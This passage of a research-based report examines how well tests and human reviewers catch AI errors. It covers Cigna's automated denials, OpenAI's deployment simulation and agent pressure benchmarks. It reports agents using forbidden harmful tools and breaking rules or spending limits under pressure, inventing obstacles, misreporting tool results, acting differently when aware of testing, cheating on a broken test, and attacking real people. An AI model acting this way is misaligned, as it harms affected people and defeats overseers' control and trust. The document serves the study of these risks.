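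With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate, and it over-relied more on the AI. When participants had initially been right and the AI was wrong, the median participant in the high-stakes group kept the correct answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Both groups gave the task a median importance rating of five out of five, so the higher stakes may not have felt much higher.

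The experiments differ in several ways that could explain why one found little effect and the other found some harm. Haduong and Smith charged people for each mistake and tested everyone under every condition, while Johnson put a whole bonus at risk and compared two small groups. Johnson also told participants a story about a dangerous disease. Johnson suggests that people who are unsure of their own judgement may defer to an AI to share the responsibility.

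In both experiments, higher stakes made people spend more time without making them more accurate. Shaw and Nave, however, found that payment and immediate feedback made people much better at rejecting wrong answers. A careful person could work out the answers to their reasoning problems, whereas people judging the hotel reviews without help do little better than chance. Higher stakes may therefore help mainly when extra effort can reveal the right answer. A claims handler who has photographs and the claimant's phone number can put extra effort into checking a recommendation, but one who sees only the recommendation has little to check it against.

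### Deadlines, queues, fatigue and interruptions

"Time pressure" covers several problems, and experiments don't always separate them. Swaroop and colleagues showed participants a clock for each puzzle and another for the whole session, so either could have caused the extra over-reliance. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of cases, not from countdowns. An employer needs to know which problem it has, because a remedy for one may not fix another.

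When a surgeon must decide quickly on a transfusion, adding a second surgeon doesn't extend the deadline, so preparation is more useful. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians, who described tunnel vision and "falling to the level of training" under stress. They also cite a simulation in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less about the case. An organisation with short deadlines can rehearse what to do when the AI is wrong, and decide in advance what should happen if nobody responds in time.

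In a long queue, no single file may be urgent, but every extra minute spent on one leaves less time for the others. The insurer needs more handlers, shorter checks or fewer decisions to review, and rehearsal will not help much. It could release only as many AI decisions each day as its handlers can check, but claimants would then wait longer.

Fatigue can make a reviewer miss errors even when the queue is short. Adding staff helps with fatigue only if each person reviews for shorter periods, with breaks or other work in between.

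Interruptions use up time that appears to be available. If a handler spends five minutes rereading after each phone call, twelve calls add an hour of rereading and reduce the day's capacity from 42 files to 36. The handler may also resume in the wrong place and skip the step that would have exposed an error. Separate hours for calls and reviews would help a claims desk, but an ambulance crew can't turn off its radio. Hou and colleagues note that responders can miss transmissions when their workload is high, so a crew may need someone to listen while the others work.

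### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, a large US health insurer. The documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's doctors reviewed the output of a simple rule-based system called PXDX. It compared each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis, and flagged mismatches. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Each month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

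At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, or roughly 180 doctors working full time for two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. This doesn't look like conscientious reviewers struggling with a queue. Alan Muney, who led the development of PXDX, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more doctors.

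The break-even rule helps explain Cigna's choice. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the list. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Even if it lost every appeal, wrongly refusing to pay for a $350 test would cost it $17.50 on average, far less than a proper review. However, Cigna had previously paid every claim for some of these tests without looking at the file, so its alternatives to a 1.2-second review included automatic payment as well as a full medical review.

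A doctor can't read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but the figure doesn't measure how many denials were wrong. One patient, a doctor, appealed against Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 vitamin D test and won when an outside reviewer examined his records. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings and didn't deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment.

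A congressional committee later asked Cigna for documents. According to a follow-up ProPublica article, the committee's chair said that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. The 80% is not an estimate of PXDX's error rate, because these were not PXDX denials and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

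Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reported in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that Cigna also tracked the minutes its doctors spent on coverage decisions outside its automated denials. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, had been catching mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, including wrong names and wrong body parts. She said her managers told her to work faster.

Patients sued Cigna over PXDX in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, allowing the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial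 lawsuit* reported.

By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and witnesses were giving depositions, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut. In September 2026, Cigna announced a $3 billion productivity plan that includes the use of AI (Pifer Parduhn, *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI*, 2026).

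## How well tests predict an AI system's behaviour in use

An insurer whose handlers can properly check only a tenth of the AI's decisions has to rely on what it learned about the system before switching it on, usually from tests. A test measures how often the system is wrong on the test cases. The operational error rate, p, is how often it is wrong on the claims the insurer receives. The two rates can differ widely even if the testers made no mistakes.

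A system's error rate in use can differ from its test result partly because the mix of cases differs. In the earlier example, the system was wrong on 1.5% of the most difficult 10% of claims and about 0.06% of the rest, an average of 0.2%. If a storm raises the share of difficult claims to half, the error rate rises to 0.78%, although the system has not changed. Checking every claim becomes worth its cost once difficult claims make up more than about a quarter of the total. A test can also exaggerate the error rate, because developers often choose prompts that have caused problems before.

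Test cases also tend to be tidier than real ones. Whoever marks a test has to know the right answer, so the case file usually contains the information needed to reach it. When an insurer handles a real claim, a plumber's report may arrive a week after the claim, or the insurer may have changed its rules without updating the system.

Real tasks may also be longer than test tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, completes 95% of ten-step tasks but only 61% of hundred-step tasks. Agents do correct some of their own mistakes, so their success rate probably falls more slowly than this. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) extended a travel-planning test to more than 50 steps (such tests typically have 10 to 20), and in another version made the agent's tools fail occasionally. Agents broke more rules in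 both versions, and broke customers' explicit requirements, such as a budget, more readily than common-sense ones.

An agent may also face pressures in use that were absent from its tests, such as a deadline it can meet only by breaking a rule. And models increasingly recognise tests and act on that knowledge. According to Anthropic figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% or less for three earlier models.

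### No failures in 300 tests

Even a test that matches real work perfectly leaves a lot of uncertainty if it is small. Suppose the insurer tries a new system on 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

At p = 1%, that chance is about 5%, so by the usual 95% standard the insurer can rule out error rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. A 1% rate would mean 1,000 errors in 100,000 claims. The true rate may well be far lower, but the test doesn't establish that.

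As an approximation, n tests without an error rule out error rates above 3/n. The earlier figure of about 720 claims came from this rule, since 3 divided by 720 is roughly the break-even rate of 0.42%. To rule out a rate above 0.01%, the insurer would need about 30,000 claims without an error.

More accurate systems therefore need larger tests. A system that is wrong on one claim in 1,000 has a 74% chance of getting all 300 test claims right, and one that is wrong on one claim in 10,000 has a 97% chance. The insurer would probably see a perfect score from both, even though the first makes ten times as many errors.

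The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the markers spot every error. Three hundred versions of the same burst-pipe claim provide much less information than 300 different claims. If the markers catch only 60% of errors, finding none rules out only error rates above about 1.7%.

Even very large tests can miss failures that are rare enough. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran OpenAI models on about 100,000 public conversations. They calculated that they would have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once only if its true rate was roughly 0.003% or higher. At that rate, a product that handles a billion messages could produce 30,000 failures.

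### Replaying past conversations with a new model

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, tests a new model on what people asked an older one, to make the mix of test cases closer to real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took random samples of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of failure, such as presenting invented facts as true, claiming to have finished work it had not done, and producing hateful content. The share of replies with each failure was the forecast. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compared the two rates.

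The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, too late to inform the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

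Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used difficult prompts, real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts to help decide whether to release a model, but they covered only nine of the 20 categories, all concerning content that OpenAI prohibits. The other assumed that each failure would be as common as with the previous model.

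| | Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | All categories |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change right: simulation | 12 of 13 | 20 of 27 |
| Direction of change right: difficult prompts | 7 of 13 | 16 of 27 |
| Simulation closer to GPT-5.4's rate than difficult prompts | 4 of 4 | 6 of 9 |
| Simulation closer to GPT-5.4's rate than the previous model's rate | 8 of 11 | 11 of 20 |

The top two rows combine the three releases after GPT-5 and cover only prohibited content. OpenAI's headline comparison comes from these rows. Across 13 large changes, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for difficult prompts. The two methods disagreed on five of the changes, and the simulation was right each time. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where every model had passed all the difficult prompts, so those prompts couldn't show which model was worse.

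The simulation's advantage was much weaker across all 20 categories. It came closer than the previous model's rate in only 11, and its average score on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance was no better. Assuming no change is a weak baseline in the table's first column, where it is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change. An organisation that expects a minor upgrade could do about as well by assuming that the new version will fail as often as the old one, as long as it has measured the old one's failure rate.

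### The size of the forecasting errors

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of failure rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If a failure really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. This is impressive for such rare events, but it may not be precise enough for deciding whether to keep a check. If the insurer forecast an error rate of 0.3% and was off by a factor of 1.5, the true rate would be either 0.2% or 0.45%, and it should keep the check only at the higher rate.

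Individual forecasts varied a lot in accuracy. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport what its tools had done in 198 of every 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 207, whereas assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 65. But a company relying on the simulation would also have expected the number of replies presenting invented facts as true to fall from GPT-5.2's 268 per 100,000 to 127, and it rose to 322.

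The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it happened in 35.2, about 21 times as many. Replaying old conversations with GPT-5.1, the model that introduced the behaviour, would have revealed it before release. A simulation can apparently reveal a new kind of failure and still give a very poor estimate of how often it will happen.

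To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using the same model. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real failure rates had to come from the simulation. Differences between the simulated and real software caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because it is easier for engineers to make a simulation more realistic than to predict what users will ask next.

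When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

Even a perfect simulation would have limits. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI still recommends trying to provoke rare and severe failures.

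The forecasts also leave out much of the work that organisations do. The researchers excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that connects to the models directly, so the sample would not have included a claims system. They also did not grade most answers as right or wrong. Their results are evidence that replay can forecast particular kinds of misbehaviour, but they do not provide an estimate of p for any claims desk.

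An insurer could, however, borrow the method by running a new version on last month's closed claims before letting it decide new ones. The insurer would know how some of those claims ended, including which refusals claimants overturned on appeal. Replay would work less well if the insurer planned to give the new version bigger jobs, as organisations tend to do with better systems, because last month's claims would no longer resemble the work. Williams and colleagues also found that failure rates for the same model often varied more from week to week than between releases, though OpenAI's adjustments to the product may explain part of that. They suspect that using only the most recent conversations would have improved the forecasts.

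### Replaying an agent's work

Replay is harder with agents because each step depends on what the agent's tools return. If a new agent runs a command that the old one did not, the old record contains no result for it. Letting the new agent use live systems would provide a result but could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI took about 120,000 records of work by its employees' coding agents, which ran on GPT-5.4, and replayed the last part of each with GPT-5.5. Another AI model simulated the tools. It had access to the original record, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool results, as well as read-only access to some live services.

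To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge model, also based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. A newer model might still detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's work with the same model and found rates of misbehaviour that OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This is evidence that the simulated tools are realistic. However, this test is easier than forecasting a new model's behaviour, because the original records show what GPT-5.4 did in the same situation.

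Outside researchers don't have such records. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the chat forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the main study, the WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. But for the six kinds of failure most closely connected to agents' work, such as misreporting what a tool did, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. A company choosing an agent can therefore learn fairly little about it from tests on public chats.

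### PropensityBench

Replay captures pressure only if the old records already contain it. Other researchers create the pressure themselves. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents simulated tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the control of AI systems. Each agent had a safe tool and a harmful one that would achieve the same result. The instructions explained the consequences of using the harmful tool and forbade the agent to use it. None of the tools had real effects.

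The safe tool always failed, with an error message attributing the failure to a fault elsewhere in the system, so the agent could not fix the problem by trying a different command. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. Each scenario used one of six kinds of pressure: a deadline, financial losses, scarce resources, a threat to replace the agent, an offer of more power, or weaker supervision. Combining these with 979 situations produced 5,874 scenarios.

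By the end of the messages, agents under pressure had used the harmful tool in an average of 46.9% of scenarios across the models. The figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 79.0%. Without pressure, most models rarely used the harmful tool, and OpenAI's o3 did so in about 2.2% of cases. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the harmful tools were unsafe, more than 99% of the answers were yes, so a test that only asked models to identify unsafe tools would not have revealed that they would use them.

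OpenAI's o4-mini also used the harmful tool more often when its name sounded harmless (59.3% of scenarios) than when the name made the danger obvious (15.8%), even though the description and warnings were the same. Companies usually give their internal tools bland names, so a test that uses alarming names could make an agent look safer than it would be at work.

Some of the increase under pressure may have occurred because agents had more chances to misbehave. Sehwag and colleagues counted a scenario as a failure if the agent used the harmful tool at any point. An agent with a constant 5% chance of using it at each stage would fail 5% of the time at the initial stage and 49% of the time over all 13 stages, even if the pressure messages had no effect. The researchers report that misbehaviour often began as soon as they applied pressure, which repeated chances alone wouldn't explain. But the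 46.9% figure combines the effects of pressure, repetition and a safe tool that never works.

### Breaking rules to finish the job

Jiang and Tang studied more ordinary rules. In one of their tasks, a customer urgently needed to reach Tokyo by 9:00, but the agent was not allowed to book flights. The agent searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight "as an exception". Without the urgency, the agent also found no permitted route, and told the customer so.

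Across travel, web, software-tool and medical tasks, GPT-4o complied with 71.1% of the applicable rules under low pressure and 54.5% under high pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance fell from 69.2% to 46.8%. Reminding GPT-4o of the rules did not help, and neither did asking it to criticise its own plan. Hiding the signs of urgency from the part of the system that made the plan helped more, reducing Gemini's drop from 22.4 to 12.5 percentage points, but the benefit for GPT-4o was only two points.

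Jiang and Tang conclude that agents break rules to achieve their goals and that better reasoning makes this worse. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-4o completed more tasks under high pressure (69.0%, compared with 60.9%) and one other model improved slightly, but the other three completed fewer. GPT-4o lost 23% of its initial compliance, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B lost 24%. The stronger models' compliance fell further in percentage points partly because it had started higher.

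*Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) has the same table of results as the earlier paper, so the two provide evidence from only one experiment. The models in that experiment were already old when the papers appeared. The later paper adds a theory in which pressure grows as the remaining work increases and resources run out.

More recent work suggests that agents still break rules under pressure, but some much more than others. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested agents' economic decisions and, in some scenarios, raised their performance targets over 30 simulated periods. Some agents began to break rules they had followed earlier, while others complied throughout, so a short test would not have distinguished the two groups.

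The paper also found that agents could respond differently to the same rule depending on whether the pressure came from the user, another party or the agent's own task. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) offers a way to study part of this. Each of its 40 scenarios has one version that orders the agent to achieve a result and another that only mentions what success would bring. Telling an agent that refusals must fall by 10% matches the first version, while a manager who puts the refusal rate on a dashboard is doing something closer to the second.

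*EAIR* (2026) tested ten models in teams of agents that could pay compensation to a simulated customer. An agent could approve up to $20 by itself, and total payments over a quarter were not supposed to exceed $40. The teams went over the $40 limit in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of those, they did so through several payments that were each within an agent's authority.

Stronger pressure raised average payments only modestly, from $62.83 to $71.96. It combined tougher instructions, consequences on a performance dashboard and warnings from a manager. The extra spending did not improve service, as 7.3% of service targets were met in both conditions. With 30 runs in each condition and three things changing at once, the experiment can't show which kind of pressure mattered. But average payments were well over $40 even under mild pressure, so the main problem seems to have been that nobody was keeping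 track of the total. An insurer that tested each agent separately against its own £1,000 limit could miss the same problem.

### Staged pressure and ordinary work

In PropensityBench, the safe tool never worked, and an agent that gave up received a more urgent message. In most offices, the approved tool usually works, and an agent that gets stuck can ask someone for help. The 46.9% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of ordinary jobs in which an agent would do something harmful.

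The result is better understood as a conditional rate, meaning how often agents break a rule once the permitted route has failed and people keep pressing them to finish the task. To estimate how often agents will break rules in use, an organisation has to multiply that rate by how often the situation arises. Suppose an insurer's payment tool fails on one claim in 1,000, and its agent breaks a rule in 47% of those cases. With 50,000 claims a month, the agent would break a rule on about 23, or 0.05%.

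Even with that average, the same agent might break the rule on nearly 800 claims in a single day if the tool stopped working for all of the roughly 1,700 that arrive. Handlers would probably be busiest during such an outage and have the least time to notice the violations.

Agents also get stuck in situations that researchers did not set up. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) argues that routine software faults and a company's own restrictions, for example on sharing data or sending customers elsewhere, can together leave an agent with no permitted way to help. Agents in that position invented obstacles, such as a timeout or an audit restriction, and presented them as fact. A handler who reads that a timeout has delayed a claim has little reason to investigate.

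The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally created such a situation when a setup error made one of its cybersecurity tests impossible to solve. AISI reported that the model kept trying to cheat and triggered a security alert, though it did no damage. Nobody had deliberately put the model under pressure, but it was still in a test with a goal to reach, and AISI presents the case as extreme.

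A model that misbehaves in a test because it thinks nothing is real may also misbehave in use, since it can mistake a real situation for a simulated one. In an AISI incident in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test, although they had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests that it believes it is in a simulation.

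Jiang and Tang call their results a conservative lower bound on the risk in high-stakes work, because their agents faced only written descriptions of consequences. Their experiment doesn't establish a lower bound, since real work can also differ from it in ways that reduce the risk. Customers may be angrier and losses larger, but agents may also have working tools, software-enforced spending limits, and colleagues who answer questions.

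An insurer can measure both parts of the calculation for itself. It should be able to find in its logs how often the agent's permitted tools fail and how long they stay unavailable. It can then switch off one of those tools in a copy of its system, give the agent claims with ordinary content and deadlines, and count how often the agent stops and asks for help.

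## How well experiments on reviewers predict behaviour at work

An insurer that knows its AI system's error rate still needs to know what share of those errors its claims handlers will catch. If it has never measured this, it may use a catch rate from an experiment. If reviewers in the experiment caught 60% of errors but the insurer's handlers catch only 30%, then 70% of the errors will reach claimants instead of 40%, which is 75% more wrong decisions than the insurer expects.

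### Differences between an experiment and a job

People in an experiment know they are being studied, which probably makes them check more carefully than they would at work. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, list close scrutiny, an artificial setting and an unusually large share of abnormal images among the features that can make a mammogram-reading test unrepresentative.

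Mistakes in an experiment also harm nobody, which could make participants less careful but also lets them raise an alarm whenever they have a slight doubt. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five experienced readers could recall as many women as they liked for further tests. They recalled between 18.5% and 34%, although Australian clinics aim for about 10% at a first screening. The readers knew that no patient would come back, may have expected more cancers than usual, and lacked the patients' history and earlier images. A claims handler in an experiment might similarly overturn a doubtful decision because nobody has to ring the claimant. Experiments may therefore exaggerate both q and r, the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil.

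Missing information moves q in the opposite direction. *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which ten dental specialists diagnosed mouth lesions from photographs with the help of an AI system. One senior clinician said, "We don't actually work this way," and explained that braces, smoking and age also affect the diagnosis. Participants said they would use such a system mainly for difficult cases. Turchi and colleagues argue that studies like theirs leave out the pace of clinical work, the patient's wider circumstances, and aspects of performance other than accuracy, such as how doctors handle risk. They base this critique largely on their own small study, but the point about information clearly applies to claims handlers, who can catch some errors only by phoning the claimant.

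Most participants in these experiments also work alone. In the breast screening programme in New South Wales, two people read each mammogram independently, so one can find a cancer that the other missed. If two claims handlers each caught 60% of errors independently, they would catch 84% between them. An experiment with one reviewer would understate how many errors the pair catches. It might also overstate how many each person would catch when working in a pair, since people may check less carefully when they know a colleague will check too.

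### Long series of tasks

Experiments on AI advice often give people 20 to 50 similar cases in a row. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, suspected that this makes participants complacent and so causes some of the over-reliance that researchers report. They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from five options. An AI prediction appeared above each biography, and one prediction in every block of five was wrong. Some participants did all 50 biographies in one session, while others did one block at a time with at least an hour between blocks. Some people in each group also saw the words that had influenced the prediction highlighted.

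Among people who completed all the work in one session, the fitted rate of over-reliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. Their time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

If tiredness caused the increase, short sessions should have prevented it. Among people who had short sessions, over-reliance fell slightly without highlighting but rose from about 58% to 71% with it. These figures are very noisy because the four groups averaged only about 12 people each. Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit from short sessions overall. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the researchers suspect that even short ones were tiring. Alternatively, people may have come to trust the AI more over time, which would happen at work too.

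Zhang and colleagues say their results indicate that common study designs may favour over-reliance. The experiment is reasonable evidence that over-reliance grows during a series of tasks, but it doesn't establish that the length of the series causes the growth. A long series is also fairly realistic for some jobs, such as that of a claims handler who reviews 40 files a day, though not for a dentist who consults an AI system twice a week.

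### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Researchers can directly measure how people's behaviour differs between the laboratory and the workplace by giving them the same cases in both. The best examples come from mammography, though radiologists there are looking for cancers rather than checking an AI system's conclusions.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not seen. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic, where their performance had also varied less between individuals.

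Soh and colleagues, by contrast, found that experts' readings of mammograms in a test matched their clinical reports fairly closely. Ten experts reread sets of 200 mammograms that they had each reported on in the previous five years. When they could see patients' earlier images, their test results agreed with their clinical reports at 0.72 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Without those images, agreement fell to 0.69. Another five experts, who read one set twice under identical test conditions, agreed with themselves at 0.77, so test results with earlier images matched clinical work almost as well as they matched a repeat of the same test. The match was weaker for some individuals than for the group as a whole.

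The readers tended to find more cancers in the test than they had in the clinic, although the difference was not statistically significant. Soh and colleagues aimed to include equal numbers of cancers that the reader had found and missed in the clinic, which may explain part of the difference. Readers would probably find some of the missed cancers on a second look even if they were no more careful.

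Soh and colleagues suggest that Gur's radiologists did better in the clinic because they had computer-aided diagnosis there but not in the laboratory. Location seems to matter less. *Radiologist Self-training*, a study of 335 Australian radiologists, found no significant overall difference between those who read test mammograms at workshops and those who read them at their workplace, though both groups knew they were taking a test.

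Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, had radiologists read the same mammograms at work and in a laboratory. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported noticing anything unusual about the added cases. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a laboratory.

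The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, so those seven were clearly visible. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20%, compared with 27% in the laboratory), but that difference could be due to chance.

This is the strongest evidence that laboratory experiments can overestimate catch rates at work, but the study changed both the setting and the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that low motivation is unlikely to explain the lower catch rate in the clinic, because radiologists believed the patients there were real and should have been more motivated. Interruptions or a heavy workload could still have contributed. Taken with Gur's results, the study suggests that the size and direction of the gap depend on what the laboratory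 changes. Removing useful information can make reviewers worse, while making errors common can help them catch more.

Google's screening for diabetic eye disease in Thailand provided an early comparison between an AI system's performance in the laboratory and in real clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics and found that conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found that the system performed about as well as retina specialists during live screening. About 79% of its positive results were correct, compared with 76% of theirs. These results show that an AI system can work well outside the laboratory once it is part of a functioning clinic,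 but they don't measure how many of its errors people catch.

### When one output in 500 is wrong

Reviewers in experiments usually see far more errors than they would at a well-run claims desk. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and about one rating in four contained a planted error. The AI in Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiment was wrong about half the time. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, half of the cases were cancers, and the researchers told the people reading the scans this.

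Few researchers can pay for a study of how reviewers perform when errors are rare. If one output in 500 is wrong, a reviewer has to check 10,000 outputs to encounter 20 errors. At 40 outputs a day, that would take 250 working days, or about a year.

Research on visual search shows how much the rarity of targets could matter. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but they could tell targets from other objects about as well as when targets were common. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably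 in this respect.

Suppose a handler catches 60% of errors in an experiment where one output in four is wrong, then starts a job where one in 500 is wrong. In Evans's study, the catch rate fell from 88% to 70%. If the handler's rate fell in the same proportion, it would drop to about 48%. It may drop further, because a handler who catches 60% probably faces more borderline errors than a radiologist who catches 88%, and those are the errors most affected when people require stronger evidence before flagging something.

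A standard model of detection accounts for this. In the model, the signs of an error vary in strength along a bell curve, and a reviewer reports an error when the signs are strong enough to pass a threshold. A fall from 88% to 70% means the threshold has risen by about 0.65 standard deviations. The same rise would reduce the handler's catch rate from 60% to about 35%. With Wolfe's figures, it would fall to about 24%.

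The insurer in the earlier example could make a poor decision if it relied on the laboratory figure of 60%. If handlers actually catch 35% of errors, the break-even error rate for its €5 check rises from 0.42% to 0.71%. At an error rate between these two figures, the check would cost more than it saves.

Reviewers who demand more evidence before overturning an output also wrongly overturn fewer correct ones, which partly makes up for the errors they miss. But when one decision in 500 is wrong and reviewers catch 35% of the errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers wrongly overturn fewer than about one correct decision in 1,400. An experiment in which each person reviews a few dozen outputs would need many participants to measure such a low rate.

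These calculations are illustrations, and the real fall could be smaller. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect grew with the gap in percentage points between common and rare targets. That gap is about 25 points in the claims example, compared with 49 in the studies by Evans and Wolfe. The effect was also larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, which claims handlers rarely do. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, possibly because journals favour striking results. But few of the studies covered targets rarer than one in 100, so there is little evidence about targets as rare as one in 500.

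The best-known data on very rare targets come from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in X-ray images of luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to see. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reported that half of the searches contained a banned item, so players were missing rare kinds of item even though they often found something. Similarly, a claims handler who regularly corrects wrong dates could overlook an unusual misreading of the policy.

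Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied a task that is closer to catching an AI system's mistakes than looking for objects in images. Their flight simulation resembled the one Parasuraman and colleagues used, but they also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure across three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, which got worse as people gained experience with the system. This suggests that people also miss automation failures more often when failures are rare, and that short experiments may miss some of the decline.

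Even an AI reviewer checks less when it is told that errors are rare. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts with a true error rate of 30%. It looked up about seven fewer figures per draft when its prompt gave the rate as 3% than when the prompt gave the true rate. The prompt also set costs that made full checking worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so checking less was the right response to false information. The result shows that a reviewer can check less without being tired or bored, but it doesn't establish how people behave.

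### Which findings carry over

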